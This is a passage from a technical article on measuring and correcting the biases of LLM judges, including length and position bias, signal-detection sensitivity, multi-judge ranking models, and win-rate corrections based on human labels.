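$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms stand for the two models' general strength. The middle term is the effect of length, where *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences and tanh limits the effect of extreme differences. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the equation, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how the model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's.

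The correction was tested by asking models to be concise or detailed. Without the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when told to be concise to 64.3% when told to be detailed. With it, the range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. An older GPT-4 version, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models with long answers fell eight places.

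The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models after AlpacaEval's was corrected for length, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also liked long answers, so the better match suggests that the automated judge had liked them more than people did. The corrected ranking may still favor long answers to some degree.

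Chatbot Arena introduced its own correction a few months later. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site added four features to its Bradley-Terry regression: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. For each feature *f*, the regression uses

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. A 20-token difference therefore matters more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

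Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the formatting features. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time between two equally strong models. That advantage equals about 43 Elo points, more than the gap between many neighboring models. With all four controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On Scale AI's leaderboard, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th.

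The estimated size of a style effect depends on which other features the regression includes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. The choice of features also affects how models compare. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and emotional tone, and Grok-3 fell while Claude 3.7 rose.

### The objection that length carries quality

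Both corrections may remove real quality along with the bias. If a judge has no length bias, but each doubling of length adds half a point of real quality, worth 0.5 in the regression, the length coefficient will still come out at 0.5 when the equation has no quality rating. A model that always writes twice as much as an otherwise equal rival should then win 62% of the time, but its corrected win rate will be 50%. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, citing reasoning questions, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

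Dubois and colleagues showed how large the error can be by cutting most of one GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters. They kept the answers that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length. Nearly all the short answers were now terrible, so the regression attributed their losses to length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The balanced win rate was much easier to manipulate, rising by about 41 points.

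The length-controlled rate estimates how models would compare if their answers were equally long, which helps check whether a model climbed a leaderboard by writing more. But users receive answers at their actual length, so the raw rate may be closer to what they prefer. Publishing both rates shows how much the correction changes a model's lead. If the lead disappears after the correction, the evaluator still has to find out whether the extra text was useful, for instance by having people mark what it adds.

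### Close pairs and current judges

A judge might also rely more on length when it can find no other difference between two answers. Its length coefficient would then grow as the quality gap shrank, adding to the usual effect of a fixed bias. An evaluator could test this by adding a term for the length difference multiplied by the size of the quality gap. If that term's coefficient is near zero, the bias is constant.

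There is very little direct evidence either way. Ye and colleagues found larger effects of bias on everyday requests than on mathematics and science questions, and suggested that the answers to everyday requests were closer in quality. But they tested padding only on the mathematics and science questions and used mostly different biases on the everyday requests, so the comparison can't show what happens to length bias. Lukassen and colleagues provide more relevant evidence from eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each verdict instead of writing text. Irrelevant changes to the prompt reversed 30% of the verdicts these models had given with less than 60% confidence, and 3% of those given with more than 90%. But these figures pool padding with other changes, such as swapped positions and claims about what most people prefer. They also rely on the judge's own confidence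 instead of an independent measure of the gap in quality, and a fixed bias would produce the same pattern.

Chatbot Arena's regression has one length coefficient for all pairs, so it assumes that length bias is constant. AlpacaEval's regression has a separate length coefficient for each model, which would allow a rough check of whether the bias is larger for models closer to the baseline.

The evidence is mixed on whether current judges favor longer or shorter answers. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. The right verdict was a tie, so he scored each judge by how often it preferred the longer answer minus how often it preferred the shorter one. Norman and colleagues tested the same five judges on MT-Bench and measured how strongly the difference in length correlated with the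 verdict.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Correlation of length with verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The correlation shows no length bias in any of these five judges or in the other 16 in the study, whose correlations were all below 0.011. The padding test shows a strong bias in two of the five. The correlation is the weaker measure because it doesn't control for quality. If the shorter answers in a test set are often better, a judge's preference for quality can mask its preference for length. Norman and colleagues used a single judging prompt and caution against assuming that length bias has disappeared elsewhere. The padding scores are imprecise, with standard errors of up to 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference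 for brevity could be due to chance.

Lukassen and colleagues (2026) found that all five of their judges penalized padding, and this evidence is stronger because each judge was tested on 500 padded answers. Judges may not penalize answers that are long for good reason. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, every judge in that test preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, including the two that had not favored padded answers.

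## Estimating sensitivity separately from bias

An LLM judge that picks the better answer in 70% of pairs may be poor at telling the two answers apart, or it may be fairly good at this but often choose wrongly because it prefers the answer shown first. The evaluator needs a more capable judge in the first case and a correction for position bias in the second. Two simple rates can distinguish these cases if enough pairs have a reliable label for the better answer.

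### From two rates to d′ and the criterion

Suppose the judge has to pick a winner, and the better answer comes first in half of the pairs. Let *H* be the rate at which the judge picks the first answer when the first is better, and *F* the rate at which it picks the first answer when the second is better. The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Then

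$$d' = \frac{z(H) - z(F)}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

A judge that separates good answers from bad ones has a high *H* and a low *F*, so the difference between them measures its sensitivity, d′. A lean toward the first slot raises both rates, so their sum measures that lean. The criterion *c* is 0 for a judge with no lean and negative for one that favors the first slot.

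The √2 expresses d′ in units of the noise in a single answer, as Thurstone's Case V does. On this scale, an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 is right about 76% of the time, the figure that *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* gives for human observers. The discrimination model measures noise in the whole comparison, so Δ/σ equals d′/√2. The bias *b*/σ equals −*c*.

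The table compares two judges with the same accuracy.

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| *F* | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | 0.74 | 1.07 |
| *c* | 0 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy with no lean | 70% | 78% |

For Q, *z*(0.95) is 1.64 and *z*(0.55) is 0.13, so d′ is 1.51/√2 = 1.07. Without its bias, Q would be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), or 78%.

To achieve this, the evaluator has to shift the judge's cutoff. If the judge reports probabilities, the evaluator can require a higher probability before accepting a verdict for the first slot. The evaluator has to set the cutoff using pairs similar to the ones being judged, because GPT-5.4 mini favored one slot on reading passages and the other on essays. Showing the answers in random order would not have the same effect, because Q's 70% is already an average over the two orders.

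The same formulas work for length. *H* becomes the rate at which the judge picks the longer answer in pairs where the longer answer is better, and *F* becomes the rate at which it does so in the rest. Comparing accuracy in the two groups makes a fixed length bias of 0.5 look six times as large at a gap of 0.25 as at a gap of 2, but *c* is −0.5 at both gaps.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a similar problem in medicine. Radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, and researchers found that this was partly because some reported disease more readily than others. A radiologist's percent correct depends on both this readiness and the ability to see the disease, just as a judge's accuracy depends on both bias and sensitivity.

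Stanislaw and Todorov also warn that d′ is free of bias only if the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, which is often doubtful when people judge one item at a time. Equal width is more plausible in pairwise comparison. Even if good answers produce more variable impressions than bad ones, every comparison includes one of each, so the combined noise is the same whichever comes first.

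The pairs used to estimate d′ should have similar quality gaps. Suppose an unbiased judge is 98% accurate on an easy half of the pairs and 60% accurate on a hard half. Its d′ is 2.90 on the easy half and 0.36 on the hard half. Pooling the two halves gives a d′ of 1.14, which describes neither half and is below their average of 1.63.

### Extreme rates, ties and confidence intervals

If a judge picks the first answer every time it is better, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite. One remedy, the 1/(2*N*) rule, replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of pairs used to calculate the rate. Another, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to every count, whether or not any rate is extreme. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two in simulations. The log-linear rule usually had the smaller error and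 always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2*N*) rule could overestimate or underestimate it.

Both rules estimate sensitivity poorly when the judge has a strong bias. In one of Hautus's simulations, the true d′ was 1 and the observer had a false-alarm rate of 95%. With 100 trials, the 1/(2*N*) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56. An LLM judge that nearly always picks the first answer would have the same problem, and its bias could be mistaken for low sensitivity.

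A corrected value also depends heavily on the number of pairs. When *F* is near 0.30 and *H* is perfect, the log-linear rule gives a d′ of 2.0 with 50 pairs in each arrangement and 2.6 with 500. The evaluator should report such a result as a rough lower limit, or use harder pairs.

Ties need different treatment because a judge that can answer "first", "tie" or "second" is in effect using a three-point rating scale, and its verdicts provide two estimates of d′.

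| | Picks first | Tie | Picks second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is better | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Second answer is better | 16% | 34% | 50% |

If ties count as not picking the first answer, *H* is 0.69, *F* is 0.16 and d′ is 1.05. If they count as picking it, *H* is 0.93, *F* is 0.50 and d′ is 1.04. The two estimates of d′ should agree when the model fits. The corresponding values of *c* are 0.25 and −0.74. Their average, about −0.25, is the judge's bias toward the first answer. Half the distance between them, about 0.5, is how large a gap the judge must perceive before it picks a winner.

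Dropping the ties would give a d′ of 1.43. The judge calls ties mostly when it can't tell the answers apart, so dropping them removes its hardest cases and overstates its sensitivity.

A confidence interval for d′ should account for pairs that share a prompt. The evaluator can draw prompts at random with replacement, keep every pair and both orders for each prompt drawn, and recalculate d′. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Treating every verdict as independent makes the interval too narrow. If 500 pairs come from 100 prompts, and verdicts on the same prompt correlate at 0.3, the pairs hold about as much information as 227 independent ones.

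Estimating d′ takes a lot of data, even when the pairs are independent. With 100 pairs in each arrangement, the standard error is about 0.13 for judge P and 0.17 for judge Q. The difference between the two d′ values is only one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 pairs in each arrangement, the same difference would be three standard errors.

### Human labels in place of an answer key

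Most open-ended questions have no answer key, so evaluators use human votes to decide which answer is better. Wrong labels pull *H* and *F* together. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, the observed rates are

$$H_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)H + eF \qquad\qquad F_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)F + eH$$

With 20% of the labels wrong, judge Q's rates become 0.87 and 0.63. Its apparent d′ falls from 1.07 to 0.56, and judge P's falls from 0.74 to 0.43. Q's lean changes much less, from −0.89 to −0.73. Noisy labels therefore make a judge look less sensitive than it is, but its slot preference remains fairly easy to detect.

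An evaluator who knows *e* can undo the effect:

$$H = \frac{(1-e)H_{\text{obs}} - eF_{\text{obs}}}{1-2e}$$

The formula for *F* is the same with the two rates swapped. We can estimate the human error rate *e* from how often labelers agree with each other. For example, two people who are each wrong 20% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, if their errors are independent and the pairs are equally hard. Real labelers make more errors on close pairs, so the correction is safer when applied to pairs with similar gaps in quality.

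No such correction works when the people and the judge share a bias. In the earlier example, a person and a judge who both favored the longer answer agreed on 73% of pairs with a gap of 0.25. The judge would have a d′ of 0.87 when measured against that person's votes, although its true sensitivity is 0.35.

Judges can also share standards that people don't hold. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that different judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best one. It also reports that when all twelve judges picked the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

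That figure could reflect noisy votes or a preference the twelve judges share. More votes on the same pairs would help separate these explanations. If noise in single votes were the only cause and the pairs were equally hard, a majority of five voters would agree with the judges about 69% of the time. A figure that stayed near 61% would suggest that the judges and the people have different preferences.

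### What signal detection has shown about language models

A judge can have a negative d′, meaning it prefers the worse answer more often than it would by chance. This may be luck in a small sample, but in a large one it means that something in the answers is misleading the judge, because response bias alone cannot make d′ negative.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether people or AI had written short German chat messages. Across five versions of the prompt, none of the four commercial models labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. An extreme reluctance to answer "AI" could explain those low rates, but not GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings, which usually ranked human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. A random AI message outranked a random human one only 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the prompt. Larger models mostly did better than chance.

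Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a model lacks the necessary information. Laubrock also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models, and these classifiers could separate human texts from AI ones even though the models' own answers did not. The later training that turns a model into an assistant lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average. Fine-tuning on 2,000 correctly labeled news texts improved the answers for newspaper and textbook material but reversed them for chat messages.

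Cacioli tested whether temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, changes only the model's criterion. In experiments with people, rewarding one answer more than the other has this effect. Temperature changed both the criterion and sensitivity. From the lowest setting to the highest, the criterion became less lenient, and the chance that a correct answer scored above an incorrect one rose by 7 to 15 percentage points. The models also gave fewer correct answers. An evaluator who changes a judge's settings should therefore measure d′ and *c* again.

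For a judge that checks one answer at a time, the formula for d′ has no √2. In Zhu (2026), *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against checklists of ten facts. It got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, accepting 10.4% of missing facts but rejecting only 0.1% of those present. These rates imply a d′ of about 4.3 and a criterion of −0.9. With the same sensitivity and a neutral cutoff, its error rate would be roughly 2%. This estimate is approximate because the 0.1% rests on about one error. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, so rewriting those items might help as much as a stricter prompt.

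### Measuring sensitivity as the gap changes

A single d′ does not show how quickly a judge's performance falls as answers get closer in quality. To measure that, the evaluator needs pairs of answers with several known quality gaps. Usami and colleagues, for example, built answers that met different numbers of requirements. The evaluator shows each pair in both orders and calculates d′ for each gap.

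The table gives the expected results for an invented judge. The judge leans 0.5 toward the first slot, and each requirement is worth 0.6 of the judge's noise.

| Extra requirements met | *H* | *F* | Accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 95% | 2.55 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 86% | 1.70 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 70% | 0.85 | −0.5 |

Accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, but d′ is proportional to the gap and the lean is constant. So the judge is as skilled on the close pairs as on the others, and the close pairs are just harder to judge. If d′ fell from 2.55 to 0.2, the judge would be missing more small differences than a fixed amount of noise can explain.

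The evaluator can also fit one curve to all the verdicts, plotting the share of first-slot choices against the difference in requirements. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the point where it crosses 50% measures bias. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses a similar curve, with the strength of the evidence on the horizontal axis, to study when language models decide to act.

Requirements may not be equally important, so meeting two more is not always twice the improvement of meeting one more. An answer that meets more requirements is also usually longer, so a judge that favors long answers will look more sensitive than it is. The evaluator can match the lengths or include length in the regression. *RankJudge* (2026) instead generates pairs of conversations in which one is clearly worse, and scores judges by a joint rule designed to exclude lucky guesses. Among 21 judges, the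 weaker ones caught some kinds of failure much better than other kinds, so a test should include more than one kind.

Clone pairs, which consist of two identical texts, extend the test to a gap of zero. Zheng and colleagues used them as a quick check in 2023. They can fail to reveal a slot preference, as happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B. They also hide noise, because any feature that might make a judge overrate one text is present in the other, so most of the usual noise cancels out. Differently worded answers of equal quality are a better test of how judges handle close pairs, although someone first has to establish that they are equal.

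### The "dark current" study

Usami and colleagues call a judge's preference between two identical answers "dark current", after the small signal a camera sensor produces even when no light reaches it. Their three judges called all 40 pairs of ordinary identical answers ties, but Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 80 cases where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling the two sets would give a false preference rate of 67%, all of it from inputs that most systems would reject before judging.

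In the study, Qwen2.5-32B compared pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. With the standard prompt, it picked a winner in 25.8% of its verdicts. A stricter prompt reduced this false preference rate to 0, but it also reduced how often the model picked the better of two answers that differed by one requirement, from 94% to 50%.

The judge did not pick the same answer in both orders for any of the 60 equal pairs. For 5 pairs it picked the same position both times, and for 21 it picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. Its false preferences therefore came from position bias and unstable verdicts near the cutoff for a tie, not from a consistent preference for one wording.

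A change of threshold alone could produce all four rates. In the discrimination model, a judge that picks a winner whenever the perceived gap exceeds 1.13σ will do so on 25.8% of equal pairs. If one requirement is worth 2.69σ, the same judge will pick the better answer in 94% of pairs that differ by one requirement. Raising the threshold to 2.69σ lowers that rate to 50% and the rate of false preferences on equal pairs to 0.7%, or about one verdict in 120, so observing none would not be surprising.

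However, a 10% loss of sensitivity would also fit these figures. Usami and colleagues make the more general point that two prompts and a few pairs are too few to distinguish a higher threshold from a loss of sensitivity.

Their larger test provides better evidence. They took 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with labeled better and worse answers, and chose pairs of similar length. Two Qwen models rated every clone pair a tie under both prompts. The table shows their verdicts on the labeled pairs, 204 per row, and a rough d′ calculated from the correct and wrong verdicts, assuming no slot lean.

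| Judge and prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, standard | 168 | 1 | 35 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, standard | 178 | 3 | 23 | 1.66 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 1.35 |

For Qwen2.5, the strict prompt produced many more ties and halved the number of wrong choices, while sensitivity (d′) changed by less than its margin of error. The prompt seems mainly to have raised the judge's threshold for picking a winner. But most of the lost correct verdicts came in one of the two answer orders, so the prompt may also have changed how strongly the judge favors one answer position.

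Qwen3.6's wrong choices rose from 23 to 28 with the strict prompt. A higher threshold can't cause that by itself, so the model may have lost some sensitivity, although the increase could also be chance. The strict prompt did little harm to two other models that judged the same prompts later.

If a judge shows no false preferences in 102 clone pairs, its true rate of false preferences could still be as high as 2.9%. The result also does not show how well the judge performs on particular tasks. On 485 further prompts, another Qwen model called every clone pair a tie and picked the labeled answer in 80% of verdicts under the strict prompt, but in only 38% on prompts that required precise instruction following.

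Usami and colleagues also built answers that differ in wording but are provably equal. They wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with two correct programs that looked different and one faulty one, and checked the programs by computer on every permitted input. Three judges called all 96 equivalent pairs ties under both prompts, and still usually chose the correct program over the faulty one. Qwen3.8, for example, chose the correct program 96% of the time with the standard prompt and 95% with the strict one. A judge can therefore avoid false preferences without missing real differences, at least on simple code.

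Whether the strict prompt is better depends on the use. A tie is as useless as a coin toss to a developer who must choose one of two answers, but it may do much less harm than a wrong choice if the developer would remove a working system from service based on the verdict.

### Models fitted to many judges at once

With verdicts from several judges on the same set of models, an evaluator can estimate each judge's sensitivity without a label for every pair. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, judge *k* prefers model *i* to model *j* with probability

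$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \text{logistic}\left(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\right)$$

where *s* is a model's quality and γ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality.

Ignoring γ distorts the results in a way that more data can't correct. Suppose one judge has a γ of 2 and another 0.5, and each supplies half the verdicts. For a gap of 0.5 the pooled win rate is 65%, and for a gap of 2 it is 86%. A standard Bradley-Terry model, which treats the judges as equal, would estimate these gaps as 0.60 and 1.79, so the larger would appear three times the size of the smaller instead of four. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, confidence intervals from the standard model missed the true scores more often as the number of comparisons grew, because they shrank around the wrong values. Intervals from the model with γ were narrower and stayed close to their intended 95% coverage.

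The data determine only the product of γ and the gap. Doubling every γ and halving every gap gives the same predictions, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the logarithms of the γ values to sum to zero. If all the models are equally good, every judge should split its verdicts evenly regardless of γ, so γ can't be estimated. An evaluator who wants to know which judges are sensitive should therefore include some clearly weaker models, even if the goal is to compare models of similar quality.

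*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when judges that score one answer at a time can rank models correctly without labels. With right-or-wrong scoring, a weak judge can still do so if it makes the same kinds of error for every model and passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. With three or more score levels, even unlimited unlabeled data may not be enough to determine the ranking.

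For example, suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3. Model X gets a 1 on 20% of its answers, a 2 on 60% and a 3 on 20%. Model Y gets a 1 on 35%, a 2 on 25% and a 3 on 40%. If the judge is always right, Y is better, with an average of 2.05 against X's 2.00. If the judge instead gives a 1 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 2, X is better, with a true average of 2.15 against Y's 2.11. Both accounts fit the scores perfectly, so choosing between them requires some labels or a firm belief about which errors the judge makes.

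Bayesian models can include prior beliefs and estimate several sources of disagreement together. *BayesJudge* gives each pair of answers a preference θ and a separate tendency to produce ties, and gives each LLM judge a position term β. The judge's log-odds for answer A over answer B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. Adding the two cancels the position term, and subtracting them isolates it. If the judge sees only the order with A first, a preference for A looks the same as a preference for the first slot.

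The same study proves that forced choices hide ties. If 60% of people pick A, perhaps nobody thinks the answers are equal, or perhaps half do and the rest split 30 to 20. The recorded votes are identical in both cases, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a pair is close or controversial has to let people call a tie.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can do something similar for scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, model the probability that an answer of quality θ receives at least score *k* as

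$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \text{logistic}\left(\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)\right)$$

Here α measures how sharply the scores respond to quality, and each β is the quality at which the judge moves to the next score. Choi and colleagues gave seven judges versions of the same prompt with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, and fitted α and β separately for each. If the values change with such trivial edits, the judge is unreliable even if its scores match human ones.

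Choi and colleagues also calculate what share of the variation in estimated quality is real rather than estimation error. They treat a share below 0.7 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unable to judge. Zhu objects that this share depends on the answers as well as the judge. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.3, the share is 0.77. If the answers are half as spread out, the variance of quality falls to 0.25 and the share to 0.45, although the judge is just as accurate. Because of this range restriction, using a cutoff of 0.7 would mean rejecting judges for being tested on answers of similar quality.

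In Zhu's data, a related reliability measure was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with a fixed error rate, changing the spread of the answers moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68.

### Decisiveness and bias in JuStRank

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) measured how sensitivity and bias affect rankings of models. The researchers tested 48 judges. They made 40 of these by giving ten LLMs four kinds of prompt each, and the other eight were reward models, which give an answer a single score and normally help to train other models. Each judge scored 63 systems' answers to 500 prompts, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's.

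Gera and colleagues noticed that some judges exaggerated the differences between systems, a trait they call decisiveness. When people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B's scores tended to favor it more than 90% of the time. In the discrimination model, this would mean that Llama's noise was at most about two thirds as large as the human votes' noise. But a decisive judge is not always more sensitive. Gera and colleagues point out that decisiveness could arise because the human votes come from many people with different tastes, or because judges recognize strong systems by superficial features.

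They then measured bias as the difference between a system's win rate with the judge and its win rate with people, after allowing for the judge's decisiveness. Most judges strongly favored Athene-70B and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

Across the 48 judges, ranking quality correlated at 0.55 with decisiveness and at −0.56 with how much the bias varied between systems. The two traits were almost unrelated, and together they account for about 58% of the variation in ranking quality. The link with bias is partly automatic, since a judge that overrates some systems and underrates others will tend to put them in the wrong order. Many of the judges share the same underlying model, so they are not 48 independent cases.

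The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a τ of 0.83 with the human ranking, which means it put about 91% of pairs of systems in the same order as the humans did, if there were no ties. It rated each answer from "very bad" to "very good". Comparing answers directly generally produced worse rankings than scoring them, although it did better in Landesberg's tests of individual pairs. One likely reason is that *JuStRank* compared each answer only with one from an older GPT-4 model. Two strong systems could both beat that model easily, and the judge never compared them with each other.

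### Whether people and LLM judges share one scale

Most of these models assume that each answer has a single level of quality and that judges differ only in their noise, cutoffs and simple biases. If so, human and LLM ratings should give similar estimates of quality. The answers that remain hard to rate after allowing for quality should also not differ systematically between people and LLM judges.

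*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, published in October 2026, tested this with 1,600 news summaries. Three experts, five crowdworkers and 17 open LLM judges rated each summary on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted separate item response models to the human and LLM ratings. They then measured the average distance between the actual ratings and the ones these item response models predicted, which they called "residual hardness".

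The quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, but the choice of raters explains much of the mismatch. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 when the comparison included only the experts and the seven LLM judges with at least 7 billion parameters. For hardness, the rank correlation was 0.09 in both comparisons. People and LLM judges can therefore broadly agree about which summaries are good but find different ones hard to judge.

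Noise may explain part of that low correlation, since an average over three experts is a rough measure of how hard a summary is to rate. The differences between criteria are stronger evidence, because each percentage is calculated from all 1,600 summaries.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
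| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

"Hard" here means above the median for that group, so the table shows that consistency is hard for LLM judges relative to the other criteria, while people have relatively more trouble with coherence. It does not show that LLM judges are worse than people at checking facts. One γ per judge can't represent this difference, but an evaluator could fit a separate value for each criterion and check that the model predicts human verdicts equally well on all of them. The largest LLM judge had only 14 billion parameters, and all the LLM judges scored single summaries, so frontier models comparing pairs might show a different pattern.

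When a person and an automated judge find different pairs hard, they agree less often, even if neither is less accurate. Suppose each is right on 95% of the pairs they find easy and 60% of those they find hard, and each finds half of the pairs hard. If they find the same pairs hard, they agree on 71% of all pairs. If every pair is hard for exactly one of them, they agree on only 59%, although each is still right 77.5% of the time.

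## Deciding what a judge's verdicts can support when candidates are close

A judge that often errs on close pairs may still show which of two models is better, if the evaluator has enough comparisons and knows how often the judge errs in each direction. The same judge may be nearly useless for picking the better of two answers to one prompt. The evaluator therefore has to start with what the verdicts will be used to decide. Sometimes a few thousand human labels can settle a question that no number of automated verdicts could.

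### Correcting a judged win rate

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on many prompts and picks X in a share *p* of them. Let θ be the share of pairs on which people prefer X. On those pairs the judge also picks X at a rate $q_1$, and on the pairs where people prefer Y it picks Y at a rate $q_0$. Its verdicts for X are a mixture of correct and mistaken ones:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

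Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

The correction can change the winner. Suppose people prefer X on 52% of pairs, but X writes short answers and the judge tends to pick long ones, so $q_1$ is 0.55 and $q_0$ is 0.65. The judge then picks X on 45.4% of pairs. The formula gives (0.454 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.20 = 0.52, which matches people's actual preference rate.

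If the two rates are equal, the judge favors the right model on average but shrinks its lead. With both rates at 0.6, a true win rate of 52% becomes 50.4%, so a lead of two points over an even split becomes 0.4 points. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of comparisons needed is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

A perfect judge would need 4,900 comparisons and the judge with rates of 0.6 would need 122,500, because a lead one fifth as large takes 25 times as many comparisons to detect.

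| Both rates | True win rate 52% | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4,900 | 780 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 7,700 | 1,200 | 310 |
| 0.8 | 13,600 | 2,200 | 540 |
| 0.7 | 30,600 | 4,900 | 1,200 |
| 0.6 | 122,500 | 19,600 | 4,900 |

The comparisons have to come from different prompts, because a judge that repeats its mistakes adds little by judging the same pair again.

The table also assumes that the evaluator knows the two rates are equal. That is a bigger obstacle than the number of comparisons. If $q_1$ were 0.8 points higher than $q_0$, the judge would pick X on 50.4% of pairs even if the models were tied. The evaluator has to estimate both rates from human labels, and Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected win rate as

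$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of judged pairs, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labeled pairs on which people preferred X and Y. Only the first term shrinks as the judge does more work. With both rates at 0.6, 1,000 human labels and unlimited judged pairs, the standard error is 7.7 points. Counting the votes in those 1,000 labels and ignoring the judge gives a standard error of 1.6 points. To detect the 52% win rate by correcting the judge, the evaluator would need about 117,600 human labels, when 4,900 would answer the question directly.

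For evenly matched models, this correction beats a simple count of the same human labels only if both rates are above about 0.85. Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none met this threshold, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test for judges.

### Why rates from easy pairs do not carry over

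Rates measured on one set of pairs don't apply to pairs that are closer in quality, because a smaller quality gap lowers both $q_1$ and $q_0$. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when X wins a different share of the new pairs than of the labeled ones, but their proof assumes that $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the same in both sets.

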